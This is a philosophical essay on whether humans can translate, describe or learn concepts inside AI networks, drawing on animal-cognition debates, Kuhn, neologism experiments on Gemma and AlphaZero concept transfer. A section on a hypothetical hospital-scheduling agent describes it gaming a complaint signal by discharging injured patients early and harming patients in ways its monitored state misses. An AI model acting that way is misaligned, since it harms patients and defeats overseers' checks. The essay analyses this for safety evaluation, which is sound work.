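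A defender of Nagel could say that Akins is using "point of view" in another sense, since a creature that represents no objects might still feel something. Akins (1993), in *A bat without qualities?*, discusses the intuition behind this reply, that science might reveal the structure of an experience, or what it represents, but miss its tone or shading. She argues that nobody can know in advance exactly what science will reveal. Something may still be left over, but her argument gives us a reason to distrust our sense of how much, because we get that sense by imagining a finished neuroscience that nobody has seen.

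### Experience and content

Nagel's argument is about experience, whereas the difficulty with D is about content. Pierucci and colleagues make this distinction when they compare their proposal with his. A state of the bat's neurons that tracks an echo delay of 6 milliseconds plausibly represents that something is about 1 metre away. English expresses this content well, although nobody knows what perceiving the distance feels like for the bat. If the network has no experiences, we aren't missing anything about how D feels, but we still have no phrase for what it picks out.

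So Nagel's argument doesn't show that an outside explanation of D must be incomplete. But researchers who know only D's causes and effects lack the ability to think with D. A person who grasps a content can draw conclusions from it, apply it to new cases and be wrong about it. The researchers might gain this ability by acquiring the missing concept. Whether they also lack facts about D depends on whether they can find out what its content is without having a phrase for it, a problem that scientists who study animals also face.

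### Why animal thoughts resist sentences

Danón (2016), in *El pensamiento animal y su expresión lingüística*, gives the example of a dog digging for a bone. If we say that the dog believes there is a bone under the ground, we seem to credit it with our concept of a bone, including the knowledge that bones are parts of skeletons. If we say that it believes there is food there, the description is too vague, because the dog treats bones differently from other food and prefers them to vegetables.

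Beck holds that animals have mental states with definite contents that affect what they do, but that we can't currently express those contents precisely in words. According to Danón, he considers four explanations for this in *Why We Can't Say What Animals Think* (2013).

Beck concludes that we can't find the right sentences to express animals' thoughts because of the format of those thoughts, meaning how they encode information and what parts they are made of. He rejects three other explanations. One is that scientists need more time, but forty years of research have taught us a lot about animal minds and brought us no closer to the right sentences. Another is that animals can't talk. However, we can find out whether someone prefers pears to apples without asking, by repeatedly offering both, and similar experiments work with animals. The last is that animals' thoughts are too strange for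 us. Beck replies that students do learn what Aristotle meant by "eudaimonia", and that humans share many basic representations of objects and agents with other species.

Beck illustrates the point with the *Mona Lisa*. "A woman smirking slyly" describes the painting only roughly, because there are many ways to smirk slyly. Listing the colour at each of thousands of points would give instructions for reproducing the painting rather than a translation. Someone could likewise reproduce a newspaper's front page by following a list of keys to press, but the list would be about keys even if the page was about politics. An activation's list of numbers also lets anyone reproduce the state exactly, but an activation that represents a spider isn't about numbers.

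Beck concludes that we can only approximate what animals think, and therefore can't really know it. The second conclusion is too strong, because it follows only if knowing what an animal thinks requires a sentence that expresses the thought.

Danón also doubts that format is the whole explanation. "Woman" and "smile" are the right words for the painting, even if they leave out detail, but "bone" may be the wrong word for the dog's thought, because the dog may group things differently or connect them with different properties. She adds that scholars often explain "eudaimonia" with long notes because it has no exact equivalent, so the example doesn't show that people can eventually translate strange contents. D may present both difficulties, because it can take any value in a range, unlike a word, and it groups cadences with legal exceptions, which no human category does.

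### Approximate numbers

People and many animals can judge roughly how many things they see or hear without counting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* notes that in 2012 Beck used pigeons' comparisons of quantities to argue that some mental contents are nonconceptual, by which he means they aren't built from separate concepts the way a sentence is built from words.

Clarke and Beck review the evidence about this ability in *The Number Sense Represents (Rational) Numbers*. The ability follows Weber's law, so two quantities become harder to tell apart as their ratio approaches 1. Telling 8 from 10 is easier than telling 10 from 12, and telling 10 from 5 is as easy as telling 10 from 20. In one experiment, six-month-old infants saw pictures of 8 dots until they lost interest. Their interest returned when they saw 16 dots or 4, but not when they saw 12.

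A common mathematical model treats the internal estimate of a number n as varying around n with a standard deviation of w × n, where w measures the individual's imprecision. The probability of correctly choosing the larger of two numbers is then

Φ(|n₁ − n₂| / (w√(n₁² + n₂²)))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If w = 0.25, the probability is 73% for 8 and 10, 70% for 10 and 12, and 96% for both 5 and 10 and 10 and 20.

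No number word quite matches such an estimate. "Eight" is too precise, and "about eight" leaves open how far off the estimate can be. Number words also combine more freely than such estimates do. Anyone who can think that 8 is less than 16 and that 12 is less than 24 can also think that 8 is less than 12, but the infants showed no sign of noticing that difference. *Counting-Ish Creatures and Conceptual Content*, a reply to Beck, suggests that animals might still have "numerical-ish" concepts. Clarke and Beck report that accuracy declines smoothly, which is another reason for caution. With enough trials, an observer might tell even 999 from 1,000 slightly more often than chance, so the infants may have been able to tell 8 from 12, but not reliably.

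Scientists have still learned a good deal about what these states represent. Clarke and Beck distinguish what a state represents from how it represents it. Taste plausibly represents the concentration of sodium chloride, but as saltiness rather than as a compound of two elements. They argue that the estimates likewise represent numbers, but imprecisely.

Experiments support this view over rivals, such as the view that the estimates represent only the area the dots cover. When thin lines connect pairs of dots, people judge that there are fewer dots, as though each pair had become one object. A small break in each line greatly reduces the effect, though it hardly changes the area. Newborns can also match the number of sounds they hear with the number of shapes they see, and sounds have no area. Some evidence is weaker. Elephants that could only smell two buckets of sunflower seeds usually chose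 the one with more seeds, but they may have been responding to the stronger smell.

Such experiments can provide what the researchers lacked in the case of the hymn. If a state represents the number of dots in a picture, it is wrong when there are 12 dots and the estimate is 8. A scientist can identify this error without a word that matches the state. The scientist may still change their view of the state's content, as Beck did. He once accepted an argument that such imprecise states can't represent whole numbers like 7, but he and Clarke now reject it.

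### Whether every explanation is a translation

Someone might object that the scientists have translated the state after all. They describe it with their own concepts, such as "number" and "standard deviation", and they chose these concepts because of theories they already held. If every explanation puts its subject into the interpreter's terms, nobody understands a state without translating it.

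Explanations depend on the interpreter's concepts. Crelier (2020), in *Expresar en palabras el pensamiento animal*, discusses experiments on jays, which hide worms and remember how long ago they did so. The experimenters assume that the birds regard a worm as fresh or rotten, and they describe the birds using their own network of concepts. They could miss a distinction the birds make if it has no place in that network.

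We can describe a state in our own terms without expressing its content. Whether the sentence "This infant's estimate varies around 8 with a standard deviation of 2" is true depends on the infant, whereas the accuracy of the infant's estimate depends on how many dots there are. If someone adds twenty dots while the infant looks away, the estimate becomes inaccurate but the sentence is still true. The sentence and the estimate have different contents, so the sentence isn't a translation. In a simpler example from Cappelen and Dever, a person who says "ouch" expresses pain, while a person who says "I am in pain" reports it.

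The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Crelier quotes, argued in 1996 that we can fully describe a thought even if we can't express it. Human language may draw finer distinctions than a dog does, so that no sentence expresses the dog's thought. But if we worked out how the dog tells things apart and how these abilities combine, Dennett thinks we would know as much about its thought as we learn about another person's thoughts through conversation.

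One study of rats shows how such a description can become more exact. The rats had learned to find food in a cross-shaped maze. Crelier recounts four hypotheses that the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez considered about how they represented its location:

- as the end of a fixed series of movements
- as a position relative to the rat's own body
- as a position in the maze
- as a position in the surrounding room

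If the rats had learned only a series of movements, they would have gone to the wrong place when they started from a different arm. They still found the food, and similar reasoning ruled out a position relative to the body. Experimenters then moved the maze within the room to test whether the rats had learned a position in the room or in the maze, and the results favoured a position in the maze.

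Beck objects to Bermúdez's claim that this method determines the content precisely, because a hypothesis about "coordinates (x, y) in the space of the maze" uses concepts that a rat presumably doesn't have. That is a good objection to treating the hypothesis as an expression of the rat's thought. But as a description, the hypothesis still rules out three alternatives, and it implies that the rat is mistaken if somebody has moved the food to another arm.

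A good description can lead to a translation, but we can understand something even before it does. A more careful critic could accept the distinction but argue that a complete description would give us a translation anyway, because once we know exactly when a state is accurate, we can write down that condition, and the sentence has the content we were looking for. This sometimes happens, as when we worked out the mechanism for adding on a circle and found that a state was the cosine of an angle. In other cases, the condition might be a list of examples too long for anyone to use in thinking, and if we shorten it to "whatever D represents", we have only designated the content.

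### Judging an aim without translating it

The lack of a translation is more serious when the internal state is a goal. Suppose an AI agent that schedules hospital care has an internal goal, G. Researchers can detect G, use it to predict most of the agent's decisions, and suppress it. But they can't say what the goal is, and they want to know whether it is harmful.

They might judge G by its effects, as doctors judge a virus, which has no aims. If they test the agent on 10,000 randomly chosen cases and find no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at the usual 95% confidence level, or 300 harmful decisions in a million. This limit applies only to cases like the ones they tested. But they most want to know how the agent would pursue an aim in new situations, especially if it had more power.

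Researchers can experiment further by blocking one way of reaching an outcome. If the agent finds another way, it is probably aiming at that outcome. If it doesn't try, the outcome was more likely a side effect. But this test works only if people can recognise the outcome when the agent reaches it differently, and the results of pursuing G might have nothing in common that a human would notice.

Pierucci and colleagues raise a similar concern about safety tests, which check for behaviour that people can name, such as deception or self-preservation. These words may describe what an agent does without matching the distinctions it uses to choose its actions. Even if an agent's choices fit a consistent preference for profit, this doesn't show that it represents profit.

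Cappelen and Dever consider designers who want a system to follow Isaac Asimov's fictional law that no robot may injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Designers can't give exactly this rule to a system that lacks the concepts of injury and harm. Cappelen and Dever suggest looking for a concept the system does have that is suitably related to harm. Designers would ask whether facts about human flourishing determine what that concept applies to, and what role the difference between flourishing and other lives plays for us.

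Suppose the hospital agent has one internal state that tracks harm to patients and another that tracks complaints, and both rise in nearly every recorded case of injury. If the designers told the agent to avoid raising the complaint state, it might learn to discharge injured patients before they could complain. To tell the two states apart, the designers would need cases in which an injured patient says nothing or a healthy one complains.

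Even the better state might miss 2% of injuries, and that share could grow once the agent has to follow the rule. If harming patients in ways the state doesn't register makes the agent's other goals easier to achieve, the agent has an incentive to harm them in those ways.

The designers can judge G the same way, by creating situations in which pursuing G conflicts with patients' welfare and observing which the agent sacrifices. If it repeatedly sacrifices the patients, they have good reason to call G harmful, even though they can't translate it. If it never does, they have learned only about the conflicts they thought to create. They could suppress G as a precaution, but if G also makes the agent notice a patient in danger, suppressing it could cause the harm they were trying to prevent.

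## Learning the other system's concepts

Researchers who can't translate D into concepts people already have could still try to learn the new concept it represents, much as someone who moves to the Netherlands learns when to call an evening *gezellig*. They would study examples until they could tell, without consulting the network, which new cases belong with the deceptive cadences. They could then judge the puzzling hymn for themselves.

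### Translating a language and learning it

According to Melogno (2020), Thomas Kuhn drew this distinction between translation and interpretation to answer two critics, Davidson and Hilary Putnam. He was defending his 1962 claim, shared by the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, that some successive scientific theories are incommensurable. Kuhn (1983) explains in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* that words such as "force" and "element" often change their meanings when a new theory replaces an old one. He and Feyerabend held that nobody can then define all the terms of one theory in the vocabulary of the other. Davidson had objected that Kuhn himself describes the old theories perfectly well in modern English.

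Kuhn holds that Quine's linguist is learning a language rather than translating, because a translator already knows both languages and the linguist knows only one. Sankey (1991), in *Incommensurability and the indeterminacy of translation*, quotes Kuhn's remark that whether anyone can then translate the new language into the linguist's own "is an open question". A person could become fluent in both languages and still find that some foreign sentences have no match in their own.

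One of Kuhn's examples is phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought bodies released when they burned. Modern readers can often work out what a particular sentence about phlogiston refers to. For instance, "dephlogisticated air" often referred to what we call oxygen. Kuhn accepts this but denies that it amounts to a translation. In a passage that Sankey (1993) quotes in *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability*, he argues that we can't describe how the chemists identified phlogiston without using their words "principle" and "element", which also have no modern equivalents. A principle was, roughly, an ingredient that gives bodies a characteristic property, such as being able to burn. Students have to learn all three words together before they can use any of them. Most of the chemists' other words can be translated without difficulty.

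Someone might object that the last paragraph has already translated "principle" into English. Sankey points out that a translator can use a phrase where a single word is missing, so a change of meaning doesn't by itself make a theory untranslatable. Kuhn therefore needs the stronger claim that no phrase can translate the word. That is plausible for a short gloss, which helps a reader follow an old text but wouldn't enable them to classify substances as an eighteenth-century chemist did. It is harder to show that a longer phrase would also fail.

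Quine found endlessly many translations that fit the speakers' behaviour, whereas Kuhn, in the later paper *Dubbing and Redubbing*, thinks there are often none. As Sankey notes, Kuhn can hold this only if there is more to meaning than observable behaviour, which Quine denies. But Kuhn also thinks that with enough imagination and effort, a speaker of one language can understand anything people say in another.

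Kuhn's account of how physics students learn the word "force" shows what learning another system's concepts involves. Students must already be able to describe objects, places and speeds. A teacher then shows them examples, such as a stretched spring, and similar cases where the word doesn't apply. Definitions play almost no part. Most children think that a thrown ball needs a force to keep it going and that a falling stone doesn't. In Newton's physics a force acts on both, and only an object moving in a straight line at constant speed has no force acting on it. Kuhn remembered a lecturer who demonstrated this by sliding a block of ice across a sheet of glass. Students learn "mass" along with "force" because they learn to use both words through the law that relates them, force equals mass times acceleration.

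Kuhn adds that two people can learn a word from entirely different examples and use it in the same way. He compares them to people whose maps of the United States have different grids but put Chicago in the same place. If D resembles "force", people can learn it without a definition, but they will need varied examples and near misses such as the joke. They may also have to learn several of the network's other unnamed distinctions at the same time.

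### Bridging and integration

Cappelen and Dever offer two options to people who can't translate an AI's output. The first, bridging, is to find a content of our own that corresponds to the machine's without being the same. Sometimes a similar content is enough, just as two people can communicate using a name even if they associate somewhat different things with it. Sometimes the contents overlap, as when a description of a painting captures part of what the painting shows. Where there is neither similarity nor overlap, Cappelen and Dever suggest looking for a content that plays the same role for us as the alien content does for the machine.

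In the data-mining example, where the AI connects some hospital patients, a flock of birds and a high-pressure system, we at least know that it is sorting things into a category. Suppose the category contains 1,000 recorded cases, and the description "exposed to river water" fits 950 of them and 40 cases outside it. A health officer could act on that description and would mostly be right. "Violated expectation" approximates D in the same way. It is harmless as long as people remember where it fails, and keeping a list of the exceptions makes that easier.

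The map-making AI gives us much less to start from when we try to connect its representations to ours. Its maps needn't name things and then describe them, as sentences do. They might use an unfamiliar geometry, and the meaning of each symbol might depend on all the others. We couldn't look for the nearest matching category, because we wouldn't know whether any part of the map stood for a category.

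The second option, integration, is to make the alien content our own. The obvious way is to introduce a word and let the machine fix its meaning. Cappelen and Dever distinguish two ways of deferring to the machine. In semantic deference, the machine is part of what the word means. Suppose a light on the machine flashes whenever the machine detects a certain feature. Their invented word "gloobish" would mean "having whatever feature the flashing light indicates". In metasemantic deference, the machine only determines which meaning the word gets. If the light flashes for a property P, "gloobish" simply means P.

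Suppose the engineers had connected the light to a rain sensor. With semantic deference, wet weather would have been gloobish, because the word describes whatever makes the light flash. With metasemantic deference, whatever has P would still have been gloobish.

Semantic deference is easy, but it gives us almost no understanding. Cappelen and Dever imagine stipulating that "iliadic" means whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean in Greek. Someone who knows no Greek can then use the word, but learns no more about the poem than they would by quoting it. In the terms used earlier, such a word only designates a content.

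Metasemantic deference would bring the content into our language, but Cappelen and Dever aren't sure that we can defer to an AI in this way. People usually defer to someone they think knows more, and an AI may not know anything in the relevant sense. How we could acquire the machine's contents also depends on what gives its states their content. If the content comes from causal contact with other users, we might only need to interact with the machine for a while. If it comes from shared conventions of truthfulness, we may be unable to share them with the machine, because it may not be capable of having conventions.

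Even if metasemantic deference works, it doesn't guarantee understanding. In Putnam's example, a person who can't tell an elm from a beech still means elms by "elm", because experts can tell the difference. If the only expert on gloobish things is a machine, every human who uses the word might be in that person's position. To understand P, they would have to learn to recognise it.

### New words for a language model

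Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can’t Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that because humans and machines divide up the world differently, people should coin words for machine concepts and teach machines words for human ones. One of their examples is a "sentiment neuron" that researchers found in a language model in 2017. It was active for roughly the same texts that a person would call positive. A new word for the concept it tracks would remind researchers that the concept probably differs from human sentiment in ways they haven't discovered. A useful word must be general enough to apply often and specific enough to be informative.

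Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that we already have all the words we need, since we can describe anything at sufficient length. They reply that describing a house every time we wanted to mention one would be very awkward, and that we couldn't combine the description with other words as we do in "houseboat". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it leaves open that a long description might exist, so it doesn't show that machine concepts are untranslatable. They also accept that someone can refer to a concept without understanding it.

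Their follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tests a method for adding such words to a model's vocabulary. A model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers specific to that token. The researchers added a new token to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model, and trained only that token's embedding. They took questions such as "How do I get promoted?" and added "Give me a ~c answer", where ~c is the new word. They paired each question with two answers, one with a chosen property and an ordinary one without it. Training adjusted the embedding so that the new word made the answer with the property more likely. Each word had 2,100 training examples, made from 700 questions.

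Next, they asked the model what the word meant. They put twelve questions about it to the model, and a stronger model condensed the replies into a single instruction. They also asked for one-word synonyms. In what they call plug-in evaluation, they replaced the new word in the prompt with the description or the synonym, and checked whether the model still behaved in the same way. If b is the model's usual score for some property, t the score of the training answers and x the score in the test, the share of the gap that the replacement closes is

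(x − b) / (t − b)

For example, Gemma's answers had 42.9 sentences on average, and the training answers for the "single-sentence" word had 1.2. When the researchers asked for a "statement" answer, using one of the model's own synonyms, the average fell to 7.0. This closed 35.9/41.7, or 86%, of the gap. The results for all seven properties, on 100 new questions, were:

| Property of the answers | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
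|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% ("voluminous") |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% ("identical") |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% ("statement") |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% ("single") |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% ("unparalleled") |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% ("nonfunctional") |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% ("tiny") |

The long descriptions scored surprisingly well, given that nobody had trained the model to describe the words. But a high score doesn't make a description accurate. The training answers for the last word were factually wrong, while its description called for a random word or string of characters and no coherent explanation. The resulting answers scored as even more wrong than the training answers, although they were wrong in a different way.

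Some synonyms would puzzle a person. When the researchers asked for ten synonyms of the "single-sentence" word, the model replied that it was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and one of its suggestions was "lack". They took this for a failure until they asked for a "lack answer", which shortened Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its tiramisu recipe was essentially "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model that had never encountered the new token, reducing the median length from 37 sentences to 4. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a shorter account of the same research, adds that "lack" reproduced the new word's terse tone better than a plain request for a single sentence did.

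The researchers call such expressions machine-only synonyms. "Lack" is good evidence that two models associate the word with brevity in a way that people don't. The evidence is weaker for several others, because training had to start each new embedding from that of an existing word. The starting word was "accurate" for the three properties about length and "single" for the other four, and many of the synonyms fit it better than they fit the property. For example, Gemma's synonyms included "exact" and "precise" for short answers, and "solitary" and "lone" for answers full of "like". Asking for an "accurate" answer closed 27% of the gap to short answers, so some of a synonym's effect may be unrelated to what training added to the new embedding.

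Plug-in evaluation measures whether two expressions have the same effect on a model. An expression can pass this test without teaching a person anything. For example, people would have learned nothing from "lack" if nobody had looked at the answers it produced. All seven properties also already had ordinary English descriptions, which the researchers had used to generate the training answers.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained a word for something closer to a machine concept, answers that a stronger Gemini model would rate as more probable than a reference answer. People can't readily see this property. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the word, and 28% of the time with five examples in its prompt instead. The small model had therefore learned to use a word for a property defined by another model's probabilities. People might also learn to recognise the property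 by reading the answers, but this experiment didn't include people.

Researchers could try the same method on D by training a word on texts that raise D and asking the model to describe that word. The replies would at least suggest phrases to test. According to the shorter account, nobody yet knows under what conditions a model can describe what it has learned this way.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

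In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach AlphaZero's concepts to people. AlphaZero is a self-taught chess program that plays better than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had already found many human chess concepts in its network. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that humans lack.

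AlphaZero chooses its moves by combining the network with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers took the continuation it preferred and worse ones that it had considered. If some concept motivates the preferred plan, the concept should be more strongly present there than in the alternatives. They therefore looked for a non-zero list of numbers v that satisfies

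v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ for every move t

where z_t⁺ is the activation after t moves of the preferred continuation and z_t⁻ the activation after t moves of a worse one. For instance, if the two activations are (3, 1, 4) and (1, 1, 5), then v = (1, 0, 0) gives 3 and 1. Because many lists satisfy such conditions, the researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to leave most entries at zero. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. They concentrated on positions where AlphaZero disagreed with a slightly weaker version of itself, since these were more likely to involve advanced ideas.

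They then filtered the candidates, first by whether another machine could learn them. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of a concept's example positions. They trained it on some of these examples and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The student improved much more after training on a concept's examples, even when tested on random positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates, mostly because no earlier version disagreed with the final version often enough to serve as the student.

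The second filter was for novelty. The researchers fed AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and found the main directions along which the activations from each set varied. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions could rebuild it more accurately than the same number of directions from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. A concept that passes is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, but humans may still know it, since a grandmaster may know an idea that rarely comes up in play. The grandmasters gave some independent support for the concepts' novelty by describing certain moves as "something new" and "not natural".

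The four grandmasters had all held world championship titles. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally solved new ones. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The first three grandmasters had 12 puzzles in each test and went from 0 to 5 correct, from 4 to 7 and from 3 to 5. The fourth had a few more puzzles and went from 6 to 7. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

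Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because the sample is so small. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. A total gain of 11 puzzles, spread over eight rises and two falls, implies a standard error of at least 0.3 if we treat the thirteen concepts as independent. The gain would still be larger than chance usually produces, but the evidence would be much weaker than the reported standard error suggests.

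It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. They may have improved because the new puzzles were easier, or because the solutions taught them to look for strange moves in general, though Schut and colleagues think that players this good already do. The student network experiment included a comparison with random positions that could separate learning a concept from general improvement, but the grandmaster experiment didn't. A larger study could give half its players AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions and see whether they improve as much.

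Two puzzles that illustrate the same concept show how hard that concept is to put into words. In the first, AlphaZero advances a bishop to provoke Black into pushing a pawn, then retreats it to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it immediately. Although the detour seems to waste a move, the pawn push exposes Black's king, so White can later sacrifice the queen and still stand better. Without the pawn push, the same sacrifice would lose. In the second puzzle, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice near White's own king.

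Schut and colleagues describe the concept as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and defensive purposes, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. They doubt that this description is complete and admit that the connection between the two puzzles isn't obvious. The grandmaster who studied this concept nevertheless improved from solving none of four puzzles to solving two.

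### Using a concept and describing it

If that grandmaster learned the concept, they learned something that nobody could define. This would not trouble Kuhn, who thinks that knowing what a word means is knowing how to use it with others who use it. Similarly, most people can tell whether a sentence in their own language is grammatical without being able to state the rule.

People also shouldn't have to describe a concept in their existing vocabulary to count as having learned it, because then nobody could learn an untranslatable one, and learning would only be a slow way of translating. A description isn't enough either. A person can repeat the gloss of "principle" without being able to do any eighteenth-century chemistry, and Gemma gave a false Greek origin for its new word.

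So use is the better standard, but a chess concept can be used for more than choosing good moves. The grandmasters never saw labels showing which concept each puzzle belonged to, and the tests didn't ask them to sort the puzzles. The results suggest that they came to play more like AlphaZero, but don't show that they could tell its concepts apart. Researchers could mix new positions from two concepts and ask players which ones belong together. If a player sorted them as AlphaZero's directions do and also found the right moves, that would be much stronger evidence that the player had learned both concepts.

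Similarly, researchers could teach D by showing people several hundred dialogues, melodies, laws and programs along with D's response to each, and then asking them to predict its response to new ones. The test should include jokes and other cases where "violated expectation" gives the wrong answer. If people who had studied the examples predicted D correctly in 90% of such cases, compared with 60% for people who had only the best available phrase, the first group would have learned something the phrase leaves out. The learners would need to know how to hear a deceptive cadence and read a computer program, just as only very strong players were likely to benefit from AlphaZero's puzzles. Some concepts might be too far from anything people know for this to work.

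Successful learners could give the concept a name and tell when it applied without asking the machine, so the name would be more than a label for them, unlike "gloobish" used with semantic deference. D would then be translatable into their enlarged English. Kuhn thought that people who add words from an old theory to a modern vocabulary have to keep those words apart for special purposes. That makes sense for "phlogiston", which carries a false theory of burning, but D might not conflict with anything we believe.

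The learners could also help with the hymn, provided that it wasn't among their examples. Otherwise, they would have learned to accept it merely because D rose. If most of them independently judged that the hymn didn't belong, this would be some evidence that D had made a mistake, though they might all have learned a slightly different concept. Researchers could then check whether the hymn raised D through the same steps in the network as the cadences do, or through some unrelated feature of the text.

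## Whether some representations are beyond human understanding

People may be able to learn D from a few hundred examples, but other representations might be impossible to translate, explain or learn. Failed attempts alone can't establish this, because someone else might succeed later. Anyone who argues that such representations exist has to rely on general arguments about what a language can describe or a mind can grasp, and on how much of real networks nobody has yet managed to describe.

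### Counting possible distinctions

Pierucci and colleagues argue that a network has more possible internal properties than people could ever describe. They treat a property as a set of internal states. For example, the property "the refusal direction is above some threshold" is the set of all states where that is true. A description, whether in English, mathematics or computer code, is a finite string of symbols. We can list all such strings by length, and alphabetically within each length, so every description has a number.

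If there are infinitely many states, no such list can cover all the sets of states. The mathematician Georg Cantor showed why. Given any list of descriptions, we can number some of the states 1, 2, 3 and so on, and use them to build a set that the list misses. We include state 1 if the first description leaves it out, and exclude it otherwise. We do the same for state 2 with the second description, and so on down the list. The new set differs from each description on the state with the same number, so it isn't on the list.

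A real network stores its numbers with limited precision, so it has only finitely many states. If it has N states, there are 2^N possible sets of states, because each state can be in a set or out of it. Four neurons that can each be on or off have 2⁴ = 16 states, and therefore 2¹⁶ = 65,536 sets. We can describe any of these sets by listing its members, but few have a short description. There are only 1,023 strings of 0s and 1s with fewer than ten digits, so at most 1.6% of the sets can have a description that short.

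This doesn't show that the network represents anything indescribable. Four light switches also have 65,536 sets of positions, and they are easy to understand. Pierucci and colleagues agree that most of the sets are arbitrary and don't count as representations. They similarly concede that if a network represents both love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (a result about the limits of mathematical proof), the point halfway between the two in activation space is of interest only if the network uses it.

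The argument is weaker still, because a network can't use most of the sets. Suppose a fifth neuron takes input from the other four and switches on when a weighted sum of their values exceeds a threshold. Across all choices of weights and threshold, it can pick out only 1,882 of the 65,536 sets. For instance, it can switch on exactly when at least three of the neurons are on, but not exactly when an odd number are. Larger networks can draw many more distinctions, but a finite list of weights determines them all. Anyone who has the weights can describe each distinction as "the states for which this calculation gives more than the threshold". So no representation in a real network is among the sets that lack a finite description.

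Such a description may still be far too long to use, and it identifies the distinction without explaining its content. This is the more serious worry, but we can't determine how often it arises by counting possible distinctions. Training selects very few of them, mostly because they help predict text that people wrote.

### Why searches find familiar concepts

Researchers who look inside language models keep finding representations of familiar things like refusal, sentiment, location and truth. Pierucci and colleagues ask why they don't find unfamiliar ones, given how many ways a network can organise information. They compare this to a question attributed to the physicist Enrico Fermi about why we see no sign of aliens in such a large universe.

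They answer that researchers have mostly used methods that could only find representations with familiar content. Probes need labels, for example, and Network Dissection compares parts of a network with a fixed vocabulary of visual concepts, such as objects and textures. Methods such as sparse autoencoders need no labels at the start, but researchers commonly judge them by how many of their features later receive a readable label, so a feature with unfamiliar content looks like a failure of the method.

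Suppose a network uses 1,000 representations, and researchers probe for 200 human concepts and find 150 of them. They would get this result whether the other 850 representations were easy for people to name or impossible. So the finding supports a large overlap between the network's concepts and ours, but provides almost no evidence about the rest.

This is a good argument against concluding from past successes that everything in a network is translatable, but it gives no evidence that anything is untranslatable. Researchers may not have found unfamiliar representations because their methods miss them or because none exist, and training on human text gives some reason to expect the second. Pierucci and colleagues accept that such training should produce substantial overlap with human concepts. Unfamiliar distinctions seem more likely in networks that learn from signals people don't share,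 such as readings from an electronic nose, an array of gas sensors that detects chemicals.

### Alien languages

Davidson doubted that we could recognise a language that nobody could translate. The philosopher Matti Eklund takes the possibility more seriously in his 2024 book *Alien Structure*. Richardson (2026) sets out Eklund's view in *How to Speak an Alien Language* and then argues against it.

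The sentence "Socrates is wise" presents the world as containing an object that has a property. Human languages have words for objects, words for properties and a few other kinds of expression. An alien language, in Eklund's sense, has different kinds of expression or different ways of combining them, and it might present parts of reality that don't consist of objects with properties. Eklund thinks English sentences can describe this possibility, as the last one did, but can't present such a structure. To present something, a sentence must be true and have a form that matches what it represents. "There are no dinosaurs" and "The number of dinosaurs is zero" are true in the same circumstances, but someone might say that the second has the wrong form, because it suggests that numbers are objects.

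We could try to get around this by simply stipulating what a new word refers to. Suppose angels speak an alien language that includes the word "flurg", and we let our new word "F" refer to whatever "flurg" refers to. Eklund replies that we would then refer to the same thing as the angels without representing it in the same way.

Richardson tries to close this gap with better stipulations. He points out that even the letter "A" can display the structure of "Socrates is wise", if we let the crossbar stand for Socrates and the other two strokes for being wise. What matters is a mapping h that preserves how the parts combine:

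h(a ∗ b) = h(a) ∗′ h(b)

Here ∗ joins the strokes of the letter and ∗′ joins a name to a predicate. Because the marks themselves don't matter, our symbols can display a structure as well as the angels' symbols can. For logical form, he suggests stipulating that "F" has a form that preserves whatever makes the form of "flurg" match reality. He admits that this may be hard or even impossible in practice, but sees nothing that rules it out in principle. He concludes that human languages can represent anything that any language can.

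The stipulation about logical form is the least convincing step. If "F" combined with other words exactly as "flurg" does, it wouldn't work like a noun, a verb or any other kind of English word. Eklund could then say that we had added a piece of the angels' language to ours. If "F" combined with other words as English words normally do, it is unclear how it could keep the alien form of "flurg".

Someone interpreting a neural network doesn't need to settle this, because Richardson agrees that people who use "F" would lack something the angels have. He distinguishes indirect from direct understanding. Someone understands a sentence indirectly if they know, as a fact about the sentence, what it means, and directly if they think the thought it expresses when they hear it. A person who knows only that "F" refers to whatever the angels call "flurg" has at most an indirect understanding, much like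 someone who uses "gloobish" for whatever makes a machine's light flash.

Richardson therefore calls a language alien if understanding all of it directly takes mental abilities that people don't use to understand human languages, or takes familiar abilities used in a fundamentally different way. His example is a language that can only be understood through mental images. This language is alien if human languages don't require mental images, but people might be able to learn it because they do have mental images. A language could also require abilities that humans don't have. Richardson allows that there may be facts people can't represent in thought at all, though other creatures could.

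People can coin a word for D today, but they may be unable to think with that word. If sentences don't help, they might still grasp D through pictures or music, as people learn to hear a deceptive cadence before they can define one. Even if they lack the necessary ability, they might be able to explain D from the outside, so lacking that ability would not by itself put D beyond understanding.
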